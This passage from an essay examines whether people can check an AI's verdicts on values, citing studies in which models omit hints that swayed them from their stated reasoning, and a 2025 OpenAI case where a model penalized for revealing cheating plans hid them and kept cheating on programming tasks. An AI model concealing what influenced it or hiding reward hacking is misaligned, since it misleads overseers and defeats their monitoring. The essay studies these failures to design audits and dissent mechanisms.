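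*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open models. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. Models acknowledged hints that played on their tendency to please the user only 53.9% of the time. This low rate is worrying for a verdict about values, since an AI might well lean toward what its developer or the public hopes to hear.

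A keyword search also found acknowledgments of the influence in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognize the influence and suppress it, though some omissions may occur only because final answers are usually shorter. Either way, someone who read only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgments, just as someone who read only the Supreme Court's opinions in the late 1800s would have missed most of the dissent.

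The exact rates are uncertain. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *CRoS*, a 2026 paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses a stricter test. It gives models wrong hints on questions they had answered correctly. The questions are open-ended, so a model is unlikely to arrive at the hinted answer by chance.

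*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look harder at option C and find considerations that actually persuade it. Its explanation would then be incomplete but not false. This is a fair defense of the model, but it doesn't help someone checking a verdict, who would want to know if the AI looked harder at one side because its developer preferred it.

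What led someone to write an argument doesn't matter if readers can check it step by step. They could assess Harlan's argument without knowing his motives. But they can't confirm an AI's prediction about ideal reflection this way, so they need to know what really influenced it.

Suppose hidden influences have swayed one in ten of an AI's verdicts, and the written reasoning for a particular verdict mentions none. If the AI discloses such influences 40% of the time, the chance that one swayed this verdict falls only from 10% to about 6%. If it discloses them 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. Developers could estimate the disclosure rate by planting influences themselves. They might tell one copy of the AI that its makers hope people would keep farming animals, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the reasoning mentions the makers' hopes. They would learn less about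 influences they hadn't thought to plant.

Developers also have to avoid repeating what happened at the Fed. Training can reward an AI for writing what its readers want to see, much as concern for their careers can push officials to say what their audience wants to hear. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide its plans and kept cheating. Developers could adapt the Bank of England's compromise by letting the AI reason in text that training never rewards or punishes, but unlike the Bank, they should let independent auditors read it.

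### Dissent from someone who can resign

An AI could easily publish a dissent alongside its verdict. It could simulate an assembly of 99 citizens and print the transcript, or have a second AI write the best case against the conclusion. In some ways this would be better than real deliberation. A simulated newcomer wouldn't have to worry about her reputation, and readers could question a simulated dissenter for as long as they liked, which they can't do with Harlan.

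But the same misunderstanding could spoil both the simulated verdict and the simulated dissent, as with the contributors' simulated vote, because a simulated dissenter would know only what the AI had given it. A real participant can discover faults in the record independently. Justice Benjamin Curtis, who dissented in *Dred Scott*, learned that Chief Justice Roger Taney was revising the majority opinion after announcing it, and asked for a copy. Taney refused. Curtis later said that Taney had added about eighteen pages, partly to answer the dissents. Curtis discovered the problem because he was there, had his own sources, and cared enough to ask.

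Real dissenters can also act after a decision goes against them, whereas nobody is left to pursue a simulated objection if an AI dismisses it. Curtis resigned within months, partly because of this quarrel and partly because of his low pay. Opponents of the Irish assembly lobbied parliament and campaigned in the referendum. Plessy's side lost in the Supreme Court, but civil rights lawyers kept bringing cases until they won *Brown*.

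Dissent can be risky for real people, which makes it more informative. Gioino (2026), in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, reports that Lisa Cook, a governor whom President Trump had tried to fire, pushed for higher interest rates six days before the midterm elections. Someone in that position has strong reasons to be sure of her view before she speaks. The same pressure can also silence people, as it seems to have done with the Fed's newer members. A lack of real dissent may mean that people agree or are afraid, and a simulated dissenter might say what a frightened official would not.

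Designers could measure how well simulated dissent substitutes for real dissent. Before inviting public submissions on a verdict, they could have the AI list every objection it expects, then compare the list with what people send. They could find the common omissions by reading a random sample. If one person in a hundred raises an objection, a sample of 300 submissions has about a 95% chance of including it. That chance falls to about 2% for an objection raised by only one person in 13,000, so designers should also publish all the submissions and let others search them.

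| Part of the record | What an AI could supply | What would still take real people |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | A log of the definition, the data and every run | Auditors who can confirm that the log is complete |
| Reasons | Its arguments and preliminary reasoning | Researchers who plant influences and see whether it discloses them |
| Objections | As many simulated dissents as readers want | Objectors who have their own information and can appeal, campaign or resign |
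| Omissions | A list of arguments it considered and dropped | Members of the public who submit arguments missing from the list |

Even with real objectors, an AI could tell each of them that she would drop her objection after ideal reflection, and it could give this reply to any objection. A court can't dismiss a dissenting judge this way, because she can say that she still disagrees. Officials who want real dissent to count would have to decide, before they see the verdict, which objections the AI must answer with reasons people can judge now, and what happens if it can't.
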